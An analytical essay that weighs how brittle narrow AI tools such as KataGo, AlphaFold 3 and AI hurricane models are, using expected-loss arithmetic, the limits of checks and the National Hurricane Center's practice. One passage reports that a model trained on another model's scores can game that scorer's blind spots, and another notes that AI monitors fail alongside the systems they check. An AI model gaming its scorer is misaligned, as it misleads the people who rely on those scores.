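Critics can object that brittle tools have no place in high-stakes work. That follows only if the failures are frequent enough, go unnoticed and cost a lot. If an output is wrong with probability $p$, someone catches the error in time with probability $d$, and an uncaught error costs $L$, the expected loss per use is

$$p\,(1-d)\,L$$

so a tool can be acceptable if any one of the three factors is small enough.

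How often a narrow system's failures come up depends heavily on what it is used for. KataGo's developer guesses, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that large, vulnerable rings of stones come up naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can ignore a problem that rare. But AlphaFold 3 gets roughly three in four of the least familiar drug complexes wrong, and a laboratory working on new targets may see such complexes regularly.

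Some failures are also easier to detect than others. KataGo gives almost no warning before it loses a ring of stones, whereas AlphaFold usually assigns low confidence to disordered regions. A chemist who tests a molecule before investing in it will often discover a mistake, whatever the confidence score.

The objection therefore holds for some uses, but not where an easy test comes before any high-stakes decision. For example, a town that relied only on the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms would have had no warning of Hurricane Lee's full strength.

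Rejecting a narrow system because it is brittle also ignores what people would use instead. The GFS, the main US physics-based global model, had an average five-day track error of more than 500 miles for Hurricane Melissa, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. When Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October 2026, the American and European physics-based ensembles put its landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, so a forecaster who rejected AI as too brittle would have done worse.

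### Opponents and optimization

FAR.AI, the research organization behind much of the work on attacking KataGo, sees the results as a warning about AI more generally. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) argue that worst-case robustness is lagging behind average-case ability. They consider it unwise to use AI in any security-critical setting, where opponents can seek out rare failures, and call for serious caution wherever safety is at stake.

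*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* warns that when developers train one AI system on scores from another, as they often do, the first can earn high scores by exploiting the second's blind spots instead of doing the task. A commenter on a forum copy of the piece doubts that this is a serious problem and thinks it mostly makes training less efficient. That seems right if developers can notice the exploit and correct the scores, but it is less reassuring for tasks whose results people can't easily judge.

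*Beyond the Board* suggests that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will be even harder in more complicated real-world settings. There are good reasons not to extend this to ordinary scientific work. When a model predicts protein structures or the weather, no adversary is searching for its weaknesses. The Go programs also learned by self-play, unlike AlphaFold and the weather models. Gleave and colleagues point out that a DeepMind team separately found a way to beat a version of AlphaZero that played at human-expert level, but AlphaZero also learned by self-play, so this result is little evidence about other kinds of training.

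These objections work well for a biologist who wants the structure of one particular protein, but less well when scientists search for whatever a model scores highly. Such a search also collects the model's mistakes, even when no opponent is looking for them. Suppose a library has a million molecules, of which 100 bind to a target. A model gives high scores to 80 of the binders and, by mistake, to 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 molecules. It is right about 99.9% of the non-binders, yet 93% of its high-scoring molecules don't bind. Protein design programs that rely on AlphaFold run the same risk.

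### Checks that share the tool's mistakes

Supporters of narrow tools can reply that people can check the outputs by experiment, with physics, or with a second system. Such checks make brittleness tolerable if they are affordable and don't fail in the same cases as the tool.

If two systems fail with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and $r$ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is

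$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If two systems each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of cases, and the second is right in 95% of the cases the first gets wrong. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in about 2.6% of cases, and the second is right in fewer than half of the cases the first gets wrong.

Checking one Go program against another can fail because both make the same mistakes. KataGo's developer tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings of stones, and all three misjudged them badly, as KataGo had. An amateur would have been a better check. Drexler recognizes this problem and calls diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks. But many developers now build their services on the same few large pretrained models, so services that look separate may make the same mistakes.

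Physics-based weather models are a better check on AI weather models because they make different kinds of errors. The two aren't fully independent, though, since AI models rely on physics-based ones for training data.

Laboratory experiments are the most independent check, but they usually cover only what the model selected. In the invented library, the model missed 20 binders, which are among the almost one million molecules it rejected. Testing 1,000 of those at random would have about a 2% chance of finding a binder. A hurricane forecast can't be decisively tested until the hurricane arrives, when it is too late to prepare.

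### When a check is worth its cost

Without a check, the expected loss from an output is $pL$. With a check that costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of the errors, it is $p(1-d)L + c$. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Here $c$ includes the cost of any false alarms.

Suppose that following up a molecule from the chemist's library costs 5,000 dollars, which is wasted if the molecule doesn't bind. A 200-dollar binding test identifies 90% of non-binders. With $p$ at 0.93, the test saves an average of $0.93 \times 0.9 \times 5{,}000$, or about 4,200 dollars per molecule, so the chemist should test every one.

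Whether it is worth checking the poses of the molecules that do bind depends on how familiar the complex is. Suppose that determining a structure costs 5,000 dollars and reveals 95% of wrong poses, and that acting on a wrong pose wastes 10,000 dollars. AlphaFold 3 got about 30% of the poses wrong for Mac1, a familiar protein. At that rate, a check saves about 2,850 dollars on average, which is less than it costs. For the least familiar complexes, where about 75% of poses are wrong, it saves about 7,100 dollars and is worth doing. The chemist should therefore spend the laboratory's time on the complexes least like the training data.

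Suppose an AI model forecasts that a hurricane will miss a city. The forecast has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case a warning would prevent a billion dollars of harm. Physics-based forecasts are already available and would catch half of such errors. But they raise a false alarm in 20% of cases where the AI forecast is right, and each false alarm costs 10 million dollars in needless precautions.

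| Check on the AI forecast | Share of errors caught | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based forecasts | 50% | 5 million dollars | About 2 million dollars |
| A second AI model with similar training | 10% | 1 million dollars | About 2 million dollars |

The physics-based check is worthwhile, but the second AI model isn't if it raises as many false alarms, because it makes too many of the same mistakes as the first.

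The rule's weak point is $p$, which is hardest to estimate for the unusual inputs that matter most. In this example, the physics-based check is worth running whenever $p$ is above about 0.4%. Ruling out a failure rate that high would take roughly 750 independent forecasts without a failure, and no model has made nearly that many for storms like Melissa. When an opponent chooses the inputs, past failure rates can't be used to estimate $p$.

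### How the National Hurricane Center uses AI

The US National Hurricane Center relies partly on AI models, which it adopted in stages that NOAA describes as learning, experimental use and full integration. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the center and its partners tested the models before using any of them for operational decisions. In *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, Norcross recalls that for most of the 2025 season nobody knew how much weight to give DeepMind's model.

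After each season, the center scores the models on the same set of forecasts, so a model can't gain by skipping difficult storms. It scores position and wind speed separately, which matters because skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. ECMWF's AI model, which predicted storm strength very poorly in 2025, still beat its physics-based counterpart on tracks, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

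Cangialosi and colleagues give these average track errors for the 2025 Atlantic season, in nautical miles:

| Forecast | 2 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind | 41.4 | 173.1 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 65.2 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 78.9 | 362.3 |
| Simple average of several models | 60.1 | 189.7 |
| Average corrected for models' past errors | 52.5 | 162.4 |

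By June 2026, the National Hurricane Center had added DeepMind's model to its simple averages, according to its *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. The track average uses up to six models, and all but DeepMind's are physics-based. If all six are available and one is 300 miles off while the rest are right, the average is off by only 50 miles. But averaging also dilutes the best model's forecast, and it can't remove an error that most of the models share. When the physics-based models all lean too far west, as the two ensembles did for Isaias, the average does too.

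Forecasters can depart from the average of the models when they have reason to. In 2023–25, the official Atlantic forecasts caught a higher share of rapidly strengthening storms than the models available in real time. NOAA reports that four days before Hurricane Melissa's landfall, when the models disagreed widely, the official track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles. The official forecast is usually less accurate in years when the GFS performs poorly. In 2025, the GFS's five-day track error was its worst in 20 years, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), but the official errors were still below their five-year average.

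With this caution, the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts from jumping every six hours. DeepMind's track forecasts have been more accurate than the official ones in 2026. DeepMind had smaller track errors for Hurricane Lowell, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner, according to Local 10.

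Giving DeepMind's model more weight would probably improve the average track forecast, but it would also increase the harm if the model had a blind spot. The physics-based models would be more likely than another AI model to reveal that blind spot, which is a good reason to keep them even when they are less accurate.

### Whether general systems would fail less

General systems are also brittle. Broadly trained models still do worse on kinds of input missing from their training data, and rewording a question can change a language model's answer. Supporters of narrow tools can also argue, then, that people are choosing between kinds of failure, but this evidence doesn't show that general systems are equally brittle.

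When AlphaFold predicts a wrong structure, a person usually decides what to do with it. A general system that acts on its own can carry a mistake from one step to the next before anyone sees it. Narrow systems are also easier to search for weaknesses. Researchers testing Go programs could play a million games, each with a clear winner, but no comparable test covers everything a general assistant might do.

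General systems may have an advantage here. Unlike AlphaFold, a general system could read a paper reporting that a protein has a second shape and might then warn the user, though it's unclear whether it would do so reliably.

A system's breadth probably matters less for safety than how much it can do without review. A narrow program that controls a power grid unsupervised could do far more damage than a general one that only gives advice. Drexler acknowledges that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. A developer who wants to let a tool act without review therefore needs evidence about how it fails in that role, and a good record as an adviser isn't enough.
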